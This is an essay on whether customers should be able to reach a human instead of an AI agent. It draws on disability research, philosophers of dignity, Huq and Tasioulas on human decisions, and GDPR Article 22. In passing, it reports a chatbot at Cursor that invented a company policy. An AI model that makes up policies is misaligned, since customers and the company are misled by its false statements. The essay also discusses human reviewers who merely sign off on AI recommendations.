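Language models may also help deaf people who prefer to use their voices. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), participants gave commands to an Amazon home assistant by speaking or by tapping suggestions that a language model had chosen to fit their habits and surroundings. Usability did not differ significantly between touch and speech, including when a trained person repeated the spoken commands. Touch therefore looks like a reasonable substitute, though a home assistant handles a much narrower range of tasks than a bank's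 AI agent.

Not having to deal with a person can appeal to people who dread phone calls. Some of the FCA's interviewees with social anxiety preferred online contact because it involved less personal interaction. But STAMMA's *Getting Phone Calls Right* says that many people who stammer want to talk on the phone, and that a live conversation is often the most effective way to sort something out.

A nurse who finishes work at 3 a.m., when no staff are available, has to wait until morning for help unless there is an AI agent. The agent can therefore be worse than the day staff and still be a clear improvement, provided that it can do something useful, such as rebook a flight, and passes on the requests it can't handle. If it can only apologise, the nurse loses sleep and still has to wait until morning.

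Customers who speak another language can lose or gain, depending on the technology. A scripted chatbot that looks for the word "refund" may miss a request to "give money back". An AI agent usually copes with imperfect grammar, and it can answer in languages that none of the company's staff speak. A right to reach a human does little for a customer who shares no language with that human. It is less clear how well AI agents handle difficult requests in smaller languages, since the phone-call test described earlier covers only English. Research on stammering also focuses mostly on English. Of the 228 papers that Toyin, Apampa and colleagues reviewed, 152 dealt with English and only 22 with German, the next most common language.

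### A right for everyone or a faster route for some?

Human agents are scarce, so it seems sensible to save them for the people who need them most. A company could let customers record a need on their account and send anyone who has done so straight to a trained person. Greg would have got his answer, and people who only wanted to reset a password would stay with the bot.

To use a special route, customers would have to declare themselves vulnerable, and most don't. In the FCA's research, only four in ten vulnerable customers had told any financial company about their circumstances. A quarter felt uncomfortable doing so. Many of those were embarrassed or didn't want different treatment, and some feared a worse deal. One woman hadn't mentioned her heart condition because "it's got nothing to do with them". Customers also have to know the route exists, and 58% of vulnerable customers either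 didn't know whether companies had anything in place to help them communicate or believed there was nothing.

The number of people who might qualify is also a problem for a priority queue. In its questionnaire, the FCA told people that about half of British adults might need companies to consider their circumstances more carefully. That would be 500 of every 1,000 customers. If four in ten of them tell the company, the fast queue serves 200 people and misses 300. If all of them do, it contains half of the company's customers and probably isn't very fast. More people might speak up if doing so got them a quick answer, but then customers without any special need would have a reason to claim one. Asking for proof would stop some of them but create more paperwork for everyone else.

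Customers also often have to declare their needs through the system that is causing the problem. The caller with the tracking number went straight to the automated menu, with "no opportunity to say I stammered". People hit by fraud or a sudden bereavement had no need to declare beforehand.

Companies could instead try to detect vulnerability automatically, as NatWest's agent does, so that customers don't have to announce it. The FCA lists this use of AI among its examples of good practice. But STAMMA has come across banks that mistook a stammer for nervousness or even lying, and a machine could make the same mistake with far more callers. Chatbots may also make it easier for some customers to talk about money worries. One person quoted in Computer Weekly said that customers, especially younger ones, feel more comfortable discussing these with a chatbot than with a person, though the article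 gives no figure.

Disclosure can still help. Of the vulnerable customers who had told a company about their circumstances, 74% said the company asked the right questions and 58% said it made changes. Malik, who has anxiety, got a call from the same bank employee every three weeks, which a general right to speak to whoever is free wouldn't have given him. Customers who disclosed may have done so because they expected a good response, so the figures might be lower for those who stayed silent.

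Giving everyone the right to reach a person has its own disadvantage for vulnerable people, who must share the queue with customers who merely dislike bots. The size of that disadvantage depends on how many customers use the right. In Lorikeet's survey, people split evenly between an AI agent immediately and a person after 15 minutes, so a good AI agent might draw away about half of the queue. But whether people wait depends on their patience and free time as well as their need. A retired customer can wait 15 minutes, while a warehouse worker on a short break can't.

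On balance, the evidence favours letting anyone reach a person without giving a reason, then using voluntary disclosure to decide what kind of help they get. STAMMA gives businesses similar advice, recommending an early way out of the phone menu for callers with speech disabilities and an optional note on the customer's record that agents see as soon as the call begins. If the way out is open to everyone, nobody has to explain a stammer to a machine to use it. Customers also need to be able to reach a person in writing, because a phone-only right would exclude many deaf people and be hard to use for anyone who dreads making the call.

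## Is it an affront to dignity to be refused a person?

A company can offend a customer's dignity by making sure that a serious grievance never reaches a person, especially when the customer can't simply go elsewhere. Answering with a machine is not an affront in itself. It would often be enough for a person to read the complaint overnight and reply in writing, which is less than many campaigners want.

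The philosophers whose ideas support this conclusion mostly wrote about morality, law and the state. Three cases help show how well those ideas apply to customer service. In the first, a £40 parcel is three days late. In the second, a bank's software has frozen the account that holds a customer's rent. In the third, a woman wants to close her dead father's phone contract, and the company's bot keeps prompting her for the account holder's password.

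### A complaint needs someone to answer it

In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007) compares two ways of giving someone who is standing on your foot a reason to move. You could get them to notice that you are in pain, and they might move out of sympathy, just as a bystander might help. Or you could demand that they get off because it's your foot. Anyone who accepts the demand also accepts that you have the authority to make it and that you will have grounds for complaint if they don't move.

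Darwall calls a reason second-personal when it depends on one person's authority to address a claim to another. In *From the Second Person*, an interview in 3:AM Magazine, he uses the interview itself as an example. The interviewer's question gives him a reason to answer only because he recognises the interviewer's standing to ask it.

Darwall also argues that to hold people responsible for meeting such a claim, you have to suppose that they can see for themselves that it is valid and hold themselves to it. It makes no sense to blame a jammed door, because it can do neither. According to Adam Smith, as Darwall explains in his lecture notes *Smith II* (2008), resentful people care less about hurting the offender than about making the offender see that the treatment was undeserved.

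Applied to customer service, the argument runs as follows:

1. A customer whom a company has wronged has the authority to demand that the company put things right.
2. To respect that authority, the company must let the demand reach someone who can recognise it and answer for the company.
3. A bot can't do this, because it can't hold itself responsible for anything.
4. So a company that lets its customers reach only bots fails to respect their authority.

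Darwall doesn't discuss customer service, so the second and third steps extend his view. The first step is close to what he wrote about trade. He reads Smith as saying that people can exchange goods only if each regards the other as accountable and as having equal authority to complain. Smith contrasts this with a spaniel that tries to charm its master into feeding it. A review of Darwall's book, *The Second Person Standpoint*, gives the example of someone who received ten guns yesterday and promised ten pounds of butter in return. A shop that has taken a customer's £40 likewise owes them the parcel, and they shouldn't have to charm anyone to get it.

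The argument doesn't show that the customer must speak to anyone, though. A complaint about a parcel is addressed to the shop, and the bot may be only a means of delivering it. Darwall himself accepts that people with a claim to compensation have to pursue it through the courts and can't insist on it in person, and he doesn't think they lose their standing as a result. But someone at the shop does have to read the complaint within a reasonable time.

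Darwall requires that whoever receives the complaint be able to see that they are to blame. Unlike a letterbox, an AI agent can apologise and sometimes issue a refund, but whether a language model could ever see that it is to blame is a hard question in the philosophy of mind. Customers don't need that question settled, because the company remains responsible either way, as the tribunal told Air Canada.

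On this view, good results don't fully replace accountability. Darwall imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet but denies that anyone has the authority to demand this of him. The man behaves well, but he doesn't respect other people as persons. Similarly, a shop might automatically refund every late parcel but accept no complaints. Even if Darwall is right that something is missing there, most customers would probably be glad of the refund, and calling the policy an affront seems excessive. The lack of accountability starts to matter when the software wrongly denies a refund.

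The frozen account fits much better. The bank has done something to the customer, the customer thinks it's a mistake, and someone has to consider whether it is. A reply next week would be of little use to someone whose rent is due on Friday, so here a "reasonable time" may be a few hours.

The bereaved daughter fits less well, at first. She is passing on news more than making a demand, and the company hasn't wronged her. She gets a claim when it keeps charging her father's estate and there is nobody she can tell. Yet even before then, many people would find her treatment more offensive than a late parcel, so the offence must involve more than an unanswered claim.

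### Managed instead of answered

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), began from how much people care about the attitudes others' actions show towards them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent it only in the second case.

HP's deliberate 15-minute minimum wait is a good commercial example. Callers lost no more time than if the lines had been busy for fifteen minutes, but once the memo was public, they had a reason to resent the wait. Strawson also lists excuses that make resentment inappropriate, such as "He hadn't realized" and "It was the only way". A two-person shop whose only receptionist is ill can fairly give the second excuse.

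Strawson contrasts two attitudes towards other people. In the participant attitude, you treat someone as a person you can argue with, thank, resent or forgive. In the objective attitude, you see them as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". You can still talk to them, and even negotiate, but you can only pretend to reason with them.

Call-center software that detects anger so that the company can keep customers who might leave comes close to this. A participant in the conversation would ask whether the caller has a good reason to be angry, whereas the software's designers treated anger as a predictor of lost revenue.

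Strawson includes casual dealings between "chance parties to an enormous range of transactions and encounters", though he doesn't discuss companies. He says that the amount of goodwill people demand varies widely between relationships. He also thinks the objective attitude is sometimes acceptable, and that people can adopt it towards ordinary adults as an aid to policy or as a refuge from "the strains of involvement". A manager who has to plan for 100,000 contacts a month has little choice but to think of them in aggregate.

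Strawson's contrast supports an argument for access to a person only if we add the premise that a company may manage its customers in bulk but must have someone prepared to reason with any customer who objects. This seems plausible when the objection is serious, but it is much less plausible that every query about a parcel deserves it.

The contrast does explain what is wrong in the daughter's case. A bot that tells her to have her father log in shows that nobody at the company thought about people in her position. A large phone company could reasonably say "We hadn't realised" to the first bereaved relative, but not to the thousandth, because some of its customers die every week.

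Human agents can fail Strawson's test too. An agent who must stick to a script is only pretending to reason with the caller. STAMMA found that other agents talk over callers who stammer, or hang up on them. An AI agent that waited for those callers to finish would have treated them better, and its designers might have made it wait out of real consideration.

A customer can't count on more regard from a person than from a machine. But a human agent, unlike a machine, can stop reading the script and say, "That does sound wrong." This isn't worth much if the agent can't do anything about the problem.

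### What vending machines show about humiliation

The philosopher Avishai Margalit argued in *The Decent Society* (1996) that a decent society is one whose institutions don't humiliate people. Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, quotes Margalit's three elements of humiliation: treating people as if they were animals, machines or less than human; taking away their basic control over their lives; and rejecting them from the human family.

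The argument for access to a person uses the first two elements:

1. An institution humiliates people if it gives them a sound reason to think that it has injured their self-respect.
2. It gives them such a reason if it treats them as things to process, or takes away their control over something vital.
3. A company does one or both if it leaves customers with only a machine, whatever they say and whatever they stand to lose.
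4. So such a company humiliates its customers.

Margalit wrote mainly about public authority. His book has chapters on bureaucracy, the welfare society, unemployment and punishment, but none on commerce, according to the contents list published by the bookseller Schweitzer. The officials he mentions are clerks, police, soldiers, prison wardens, teachers, social workers and judges. His examples include some private employers, such as Americans who hire illegal immigrants from Mexico, but applying his view to shops and banks means extending it.

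An obvious objection is that most people who buy drinks or get cash from a machine, or scan their own groceries, would be puzzled to hear that this was humiliating. Margalit would agree that the machine doesn't insult them, because he thinks only people can humiliate, although they can do so without intending to. In his view, whether customers are humiliated therefore depends on what the people who installed the machine have done.

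Someone buying a drink from a vending machine doesn't need to talk to anyone unless the machine keeps the money and no drink comes out. Then the buyer looks for a phone number on the side. A bot with no way to reach a person is like a vending machine with no number on it. Losing £2 to such a machine isn't humiliating, but losing a month's rent to it could be. The vending machine comparison therefore shows that automation isn't an insult in itself, but it doesn't defend a company that gives customers nobody to tell when its automation goes wrong.

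Margalit also accepted that it can be right to treat people as numbers or machines, as in operating theatres and sports competitions. Tracking numbers are another example, since they help the shop find the parcel and no customer has a sound reason to mind them.

Only people can humiliate, so a storm that cuts off a bank's phones humiliates nobody. The loop that trapped Amy Pollick in PayPal's chat may also have begun as an accident. It would start to meet Margalit's condition if employees knew customers were stuck in it and left it running.

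The claim that refusing a customer a person is an affront to dignity is weakest for minor complaints, such as a late parcel. Lukes objects that Margalit's examples of humiliation are too varied to involve the same wrong, since they range from the degradation of Jews in the camps to a French school's ban on headscarves. A customer who has spent twenty minutes arguing with a bot about shoes is annoyed, and calling that humiliation makes the word less useful.

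The dignity objection fits the case of a frozen bank account best, because the customer can't pay the rent or perhaps buy food, and doesn't know how to change this. But the freeze took away the customer's control, and a sympathetic voice on the phone doesn't give it back. The law also often bars banks that suspect money laundering from telling the customer why the account is frozen. A human agent may only be able to take down the customer's side, say what documents would help and explain how to get money for food in the meantime, but that is still much more help than a bot repeating that the account is "under review".

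In the daughter's case, the company hasn't taken control of anything vital. People could reasonably disagree about whether it has humiliated her, because that depends on what its bot's repeated request for her father means. It seems fairer to call the company's conduct thoughtless than humiliating.

### A rank that everyone holds

In 1606, officers in London stopped the Countess of Rutland's coach and arrested her over a debt of £1,000. The Star Chamber, a royal court, ruled the arrest illegal, partly because a countess's dignity protected her from arrest for debt. Ordinary debtors had no such protection. Today, officers cannot seize anyone for a debt in this way.

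In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, Waldron (2009) argues that dignity used to mean high rank, and that modern societies extended this rank to everyone rather than abolishing it. On his account, each person now has something of the standing that once belonged to the nobility, including being able to "demand to be heard".

Waldron finds this most clearly in legal hearings. Before a court applies a rule to someone, it listens to that person's side and gives reasons that respond to it. Officials dealing with a rabid animal or a dilapidated house don't have to do this, because neither has a point of view. Waldron quotes the legal philosopher David Luban, who says that a system that gagged one side in a lawsuit would treat that person's story "as if it did not exist".

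An argument about customers can be built on this:

1. Everyone has a high and equal rank.
2. People of that rank are entitled to a hearing before an institution settles something that seriously affects them.
3. A hearing needs someone who can take in their side of the story and respond to it with reasons.
4. A bot that only applies the company's rules can't do this.
5. So a company must provide a person before it settles such matters.

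Waldron's lectures are about law and the state, not customers. The hearings he has in mind include an impartial tribunal and evidence and argument from both sides, which no call centre offers. He also thinks dignity matters so much in law because the law is coercive and can lock people up, but a shop has no such power and its customers can leave.

This reply is good up to a point in the case of the parcel. The customer can buy the next pair of shoes elsewhere, and shops that treat people badly may lose trade. But going elsewhere doesn't recover the £40 the customer has already paid or get them an answer.

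Telling customers they can go elsewhere is a poor reply to someone whose account the bank has frozen, because they can't take the money to another bank. A bank that freezes an account to comply with money-laundering rules is also doing some of the state's work, so Waldron's argument applies to it more directly than to most companies. The daughter never chose the phone company and can't leave until it lets her close the contract.

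Even where customers are free to leave, they may be entitled to more than a good bargain. In *Market Virtues and Respect for Human Dignity*, Calderón Gómez, Talisse and Weymark (2020) reply to two economists who defended markets on the ground that both sides benefit and intend each other to. They object that people can intend a mutual benefit and still fail to show the respect the other person deserves. They use Immanuel Kant's idea of dignity as a worth above any price, which Waldron thinks is different from rank. Philosophers who agree that dignity matters in trade may therefore disagree about what it is.

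If dignity is a rank, there may also be something wrong with companies giving valuable customers a person and everyone else a bot. Waldron distinguishes a status that anyone might come to have, such as bankruptcy, from one that marks people as a different kind of person, such as slavery. Dignity rules out only the second. Paying extra for a priority phone line is more like buying a first-class ticket than belonging to a higher caste. It would be more troubling if software secretly ranked customers by how much they were likely to spend and gave the lowest group no way to reach a person.

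Waldron admits that some aristocratic privileges can't be extended to everyone, and that others change when they are extended. A nobleman's right to have his voice counted in affairs of state has become one vote among millions. A duke could also expect someone to attend to him at once, a right that probably becomes a place in a queue when everyone has it.

### Could we drop the word "dignity"?

In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept in medical ethics" that could be dropped "without any loss of content", according to *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020). She thought respect for persons and their autonomy already covered everything useful in it.

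The example of the late parcel supports Macklin's argument. The shop should tell the truth about where the parcel is, refund the money if it's lost and not waste the customer's time. Someone who accepts these duties learns nothing more from being told that the customer also has dignity.

Her critics replied that respecting people's dignity means more than respecting their autonomy. According to BioEdge, the philosopher Linda Barclay argues that patients' dignity can be injured when staff treat them as social inferiors. Barclay cites research describing the rudeness, indifference and contempt that sick, homeless and poor people face every day. A nurse could respect a patient's autonomy by getting consent for every procedure and still be contemptuous throughout.

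Waldron is more dismissive. He says Macklin objects to the word "dignity" because she dislikes the Catholic positions on abortion and stem cells that people use it to defend. That may be true, but it doesn't show she's wrong. His account of rank is a better answer to her, because it explains why a ban on degrading treatment and a right to a hearing belong together.

The daughter's case is a fair test of the dispute. Something has gone wrong when the bot asks for her father a third time, even though the contract will close eventually. Nobody has restricted her choices, so "autonomy" is the wrong word for the problem, but "respect" or "consideration" would do. Macklin may therefore be right that we can manage without the word "dignity". We would still need the ideas philosophers have used it to express, such as a complainant's authority and the right to a hearing.

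### The dignity of the person who answers

If every customer can demand a person, someone has to serve them. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" for managing one's feelings, as part of a paid job, to display the emotions the job requires. Employers wanted the flight attendants she studied to be warm and the debt collectors to be harsh. Call-centre work often requires similar effort, since agents have to stay friendly while apologising for decisions they didn't make.

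Many call-centre employees also face abuse. In *The Customer Is Not Always Right* (2004), Grandey, Dickter and Sin surveyed 198 employees at two call centres, who reported verbal aggression from customers an average of about ten times a day. Those who faced it more often or found it more stressful were more emotionally exhausted. Those who felt more threatened were also more likely to fake calm or vent their feelings. The study is old, covers only two workplaces and relies on employees' memories, so its average may not hold for other call centres. But it does show that giving customers access to a person can harm that person.

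None of the arguments for the customer's dignity permits a caller to abuse the agent. For Waldron, everyone can demand a hearing and their equals have to listen, so the agent has the same rank as the caller. Waldron also quotes Kant's advice, "Be no man's lackey", and Kant's view that bowing and scraping is unworthy of a human being. Darwall holds that the authority to complain is mutual. An agent whom a caller insults therefore has a complaint too, and a company that forbids its agents to end abusive calls fails to respect that complaint.

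A bot can take abuse that would otherwise fall on human agents, which is an advantage of automation. However, the calls that still reach people may be the worst ones. Alibaba's workers did badly with customers who had already become frustrated with the AI agent, and customers who have spent half an hour looking for a way out of a chatbot are likely to be less polite. Hiding the human agents could therefore make their jobs worse. Letting customers reach them early would bring in more calls but probably calmer ones, and it isn't clear which effect would matter more to the agents.

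How the company designs the job also affects how bad it is. A London School of Economics review discusses the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's book about officials who deal with the public. It notes that working conditions in public agencies often undermine employees' ability to act well, and that what looks like a bad attitude may be a rational response to an underfunded organisation. This probably applies to call centres too. An agent with four minutes per call and no power to give refunds will struggle to treat anyone with respect for long.

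There is some evidence that the job can be better than this. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, customers were more polite to support agents after the agents got an AI assistant, probably because customers whose problems get solved have less reason to be angry. If so, giving agents better tools and more authority would help both them and customers, though it would cost the company more than a script does.

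The arguments for a right to reach a human hold only if the company meets its duty to give agents enough time, training and authority to do the job, and the right to hang up on abusive callers.

### Feeling disrespected and being disrespected

Researchers have tested whether people feel that machines treat them with less respect, though mostly outside customer service. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments that asked people how just they found decisions made by algorithms. People applied much the same standards of justice that earlier research had found for human decisions. Their concerns included arbitrariness, indignity and being judged by generalisations.

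But the fact that a machine had made the decision gave people some reasons to think it unjust and other reasons to think it less so. The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same people could compare several styles, so Binns and colleagues doubt that there is a single best way to explain such decisions. A bank is therefore unlikely to remove the indignity of an automated refusal just by wording it better.

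In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (Lee, 2018), people read about workplace decisions made by either an algorithm or a human manager. They thought the two were about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but that the algorithm was less fair at hiring and evaluating employees. Some of their negative feeling about those decisions came from finding it dehumanising to be evaluated by a machine. Similarly, in customer surveys, people accept a bot for a password reset but not for a disputed charge.

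These experiments are older than today's AI agents, and they asked people to judge imagined decisions. The newer experiments on AI labels used language models, but they measured how heard people felt and how empathetic they found a reply, which is close to feeling respected but not the same. The low ratings that Alibaba's customers gave its AI agent are even harder to interpret, because customers could have had many reasons for them, including that the agent was long-winded.

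Some of the resentment seems to be about money. Castelo and colleagues found that a discount was enough to stop people rating service bots lower. Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while dignity is above all price. If a discount can make up for the bot, those customers were probably objecting to an unfair bargain rather than an injury to their dignity.

Even a perfect measure of these feelings wouldn't show whether companies are wronging anyone. Margalit insisted that people can feel humiliated without a sound reason, and that they can have a sound reason without feeling humiliated. A customer might feel insulted by a bot that refunds their money in ten seconds, though it's hard to see what the company did wrong. But HP's callers who believed the recording about longer waiting times may have felt nothing worse than boredom, even though the company was deliberately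 wasting their time and misleading them about it.

Lukes points out that this distinction is difficult to apply because Margalit gives no clear way to identify a sound reason when people disagree. Margalit did suggest presuming that vulnerable minorities are right when they say a gesture towards them is humiliating. That seems a sensible starting point for someone who stammers and can't get past a voice menu, because other callers may never notice the obstacle. It helps less with a general dislike of bots, which most customers share.

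A company that knows its bot upsets bereaved people has a reason to change it, whether or not their dignity is at stake. But customers may grow so used to AI agents in the next few years that hardly anyone feels slighted by them. Even then, someone whose bank has wrongly frozen their rent money would have just as strong a claim to an answer as they do now.

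## Must the person who answers be able to decide anything?

Customers with a simple question don't need someone who can make decisions, but those disputing something the company has done need someone who can change it, which an agent limited to reading a script can't do. The first person to answer doesn't need that authority. For small sums, an automated system that can settle the dispute may serve the customer better than a person who can't.

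### What a good listener can't provide

A customer whose bank has frozen the account holding their rent money might want three things from whoever answers. The first is to be heard, by someone who takes in their side of the story. The second is discretion, from someone who looks at their particular case and can change the result, even if the usual rule would give a different one. The third is for someone to answer for the outcome by giving the bank's actual reason, standing behind it, and putting things right if the bank was wrong.

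A company can provide a hearing, discretion or accountability without providing the other two. Jake Moffatt got a hearing from an Air Canada employee but no refund. The tribunal then held the airline responsible for the outcome, although nobody at the airline had used discretion in his favour. A specialist who settles a case overnight uses discretion without hearing from the customer.

### Having a say when it's too late

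In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether being heard matters in itself. An experimenter set a work goal for 179 undergraduates. Some students could give their views before the experimenter chose the goal, and others only afterwards, when nothing they said could change it. A third group could not give their views at all.

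Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke too late rated it less fair, but still fairer than those who had no say. Feeling in control explained only some of the benefit of speaking.

If customers react the same way, a powerless human agent who listens does some good, though less than one who can still change the decision. But the students had little at stake and gave their views only once. Someone who can't pay the rent and has already told the same story to four agents may get much less comfort from telling it again.

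If listening makes a refusal feel fairer, companies have a reason to hire polite people with no authority. Doing so can raise satisfaction scores and, according to Dukes and Zhu's model, may also save on refunds. The students who spoke late at least had no influence to lose, but a customer who hears "I'll see what I can do" from an agent who can do nothing may wait for help instead of looking for it elsewhere. An honest agent would say at once, "I can't unfreeze the account, but I'll record what you've told me, and the fraud team will decide by four o'clock."

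The experiment doesn't show whether talking to an AI agent would have the same effect. In the newer experiments on AI labels, people felt less heard once they learned that a machine had written the reply, so the benefit is probably smaller with an AI agent.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

A customer can have a right to talk to a human without having a right to have a human decide the case. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of the latter: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide instead, and a ban on machines making certain decisions. The African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have all endorsed some version of this right.

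In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, looks for a good justification for such a right and doesn't find one. He writes about state decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, and about software that predicts from past data.

Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq thinks her story is a misleading argument for giving everyone access to a human reviewer, because people whom the machine rightly refused will appeal too, and the reviewer can't easily tell them apart from people like Taylor. Wealth, education or social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

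Suppose a bot refuses 1,000 refunds, and 100 of those refusals are wrong. Half of the wrongly refused customers appeal to a human reviewer, who judges 80% of appeals correctly. The reviewer corrects 40 mistakes, which leaves 60. If 100 of the 900 rightly refused customers also appeal, the reviewer wrongly pays 20 of them, and the total number of mistakes falls from 100 to 80. But if 300 rightly refused customers appeal, the reviewer wrongly pays 60, and the total rises to 120.

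Huq has some evidence for this. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Studies of probation officers found that their predictions became less accurate overall when they overrode a risk score.

Huq also doubts that people always feel more respected by a human decision-maker. An official may rush through the case or dislike the person, and some people would rather not have a powerful stranger examine their failings. He argues that the hope of mercy doesn't justify a right either, because nobody is entitled to mercy. He acknowledges research linking being heard by an official with obeying the law more later, but notes that other researchers have challenged it.

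He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The system would have to use sound data and meet common industry standards, and auditors would look for errors across all its cases. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) agrees with him and suggests that the public may eventually call for decisions by AI.

Huq's argument is weaker for refunds than for bail. If a reviewer wrongly reverses a bail decision, someone may commit a violent crime, and an undeserved welfare payment may use up money that another claimant needs. But a shop that pays an undeserved £40 refund bears most of the loss. The 120 mistakes in the example could therefore be better than the original 100. Sixty of them are overpayments by a company, and the number of customers wrongly out of pocket falls from 100 to 60. Frozen accounts are closer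 to Huq's cases, because the money in them may belong to the victim of a scam.

Huq also argues that new reasons often can't change the result. If the law lists the only facts that matter, the machine already has them, so a person has nothing to add. This argument holds only if the record is right. At Alibaba, the AI agent correctly read a refund record, but someone had left the service fee out of it. Huq would tell the company to fix the refund form, and it should, but the customer also needs the missing money.

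Individual complaints can also show a company that its system needs fixing. Cursor learned from angry customers that its chatbot had invented a policy. Huq accepts that reviewing individual cases may help diagnose a wider fault, but he prefers audits. Audits might be enough for a government agency under pressure to be accurate, but a company that profits from wrongful refusals has less reason to look for them.

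Huq's article also predates today's AI agents. He thought machine-learning tools were unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, which would include whether to make an exception for a bereaved customer. A language model can at least process a reason that no one listed in advance, so the line between human and machine work is less clear than it was in 2020. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more generally to arguments that start from human flaws. They say decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates can miss.

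### Tasioulas on judges who answer for their decisions

The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends human judges without claiming that they make fewer mistakes. He begins with Plato's comparison of two doctors. The first rushes between enslaved patients, prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing, while the second questions free patients, explains the illness and prescribes only with their consent. Tasioulas thinks that courts should treat people as the second doctor treats his patients, and that this has value beyond getting the right results.

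One of the values Tasioulas has in mind is explainability. A judge should give a reason that both justifies the decision and actually led to it. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. It was often right, but for a bad reason. If a second program explained the classifier's answer with a sensible paragraph about the shape of the animal's head, that explanation would be what he calls "fool's gold", because the classifier had relied on the snow.

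Banks can easily explain a decision with a plausible reason that may have little to do with the real one. Suppose fraud software freezes an account because of a statistical pattern, and an AI agent then writes a fluent message about "unusual activity". The customer is no better informed if a human agent reads the same message from a script.

Tasioulas's second value is answerability. A judge commits to a decision in one person's case and can answer to that person for it. Tasioulas accepts that the people who design and adopt an automated system are also responsible, but their responsibility is spread across everyone the system affects. He thinks people have reason to want someone who is more directly responsible to them, even when they lose. His third value is reciprocity, which judges and citizens achieve when they reason about the same rules and respond to each other's arguments.

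This defence gives little support to a right to reach just any human agent. An employee who explains a freeze that software imposed hasn't made a decision and can't answer for one in Tasioulas's sense. His argument supports access to a person who reviews the evidence and then either lifts the freeze or takes responsibility for keeping it.

Tasioulas leaves open how much these values should count against speed and accuracy, and he accepts that real judges often fall short of the ideal. He takes a firmer position in a white paper from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI (2024), which proposes a qualified human right to a human decision, secured through bans, opt-outs or appeals. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that a machine's decision can be an injustice even if human experts agree with it, but limits this claim to cases where fundamental interests are at stake, especially life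 and liberty. A late parcel falls far short of that threshold, while a freeze that leaves someone unable to buy food comes closer, though it is still much less serious than a prison sentence.

Huq and Tasioulas could agree about how often people and machines make mistakes and still disagree about the right, because Tasioulas thinks an answerable decision-maker may be worth some extra mistakes. He quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even knowing that the judge might make more errors. In customer service, we can partly avoid the dispute by letting customers choose, because someone who appeals to a person over a £40 refund takes most of the risk that the person will get it wrong.

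### Why Article 22 rarely helps customers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the best-known version of the right. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It has applied since May 2018 and covers private companies and many public bodies.

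The article lets a company automate such a decision only if this is necessary for its contract with the customer, if the customer explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the customer can still obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards let the customer be heard, and they provide for discretion if the person who intervenes can change the result. They don't clearly require anyone to answer for the outcome.

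Most service contacts fall below the GDPR's threshold. When a customer resets a password or asks where a parcel is, the company isn't making any significant decision about them. A bot that refuses a £40 refund does make a decision, but the customer keeps any legal claim they had, and £40 seldom changes anyone's circumstances much. The GDPR's examples are more serious: automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment without human involvement. The bereaved daughter probably isn't covered either, since the phone company's bot hasn't decided anything about her.

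The threshold isn't a fixed sum, though. According to Huq, European data protection regulators say in their guidance that targeted advertising doesn't usually qualify, but might if the advertiser knows about a person's vulnerabilities. By the same reasoning, a refusal that is trivial for most customers might be significant for someone with no savings.

A frozen account may well qualify, because the customer can't use their money and may miss a rent payment or go without food. But if an employee properly reviewed the fraud alert before the bank acted, the decision wasn't solely automated. If a money-laundering law authorised the automated freeze, the customer has to rely on whatever safeguards that law contains.

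Adding an employee at the end isn't always enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score might face a similar argument. In their guidance, the regulators likewise look for a person who "reviews and takes account of other factors in making the final decision".

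Even when Article 22 applies, it entitles the customer to have a person involved in the decision, not necessarily to a phone call. Spain's right to ask for a supervisor and the EU's rule on human intervention in financial services are separate from Article 22.

### When the reviewer only signs

Companies and governments can add a person to an automated process without changing any of its decisions. Tech Policy Press's *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* warns that companies can avoid Article 22 by adding human review departments, which shifts the burden to reviewers with little power.

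AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool recommend rulings on unemployment benefits. A human referee would review each recommendation, then sign and issue the decision if they agreed with it. If they disagreed, they would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The state hoped to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. At that pace, one referee could issue 96 rulings in an eight-hour day. The time pressure, the extra work of revising and the prospect of an investigation would give even a conscientious referee good reasons to sign.

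*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Green found that they assume, without testing it, that people can do the oversight expected of them, and the evidence suggests they can't. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and provide evidence that any human oversight of it works.

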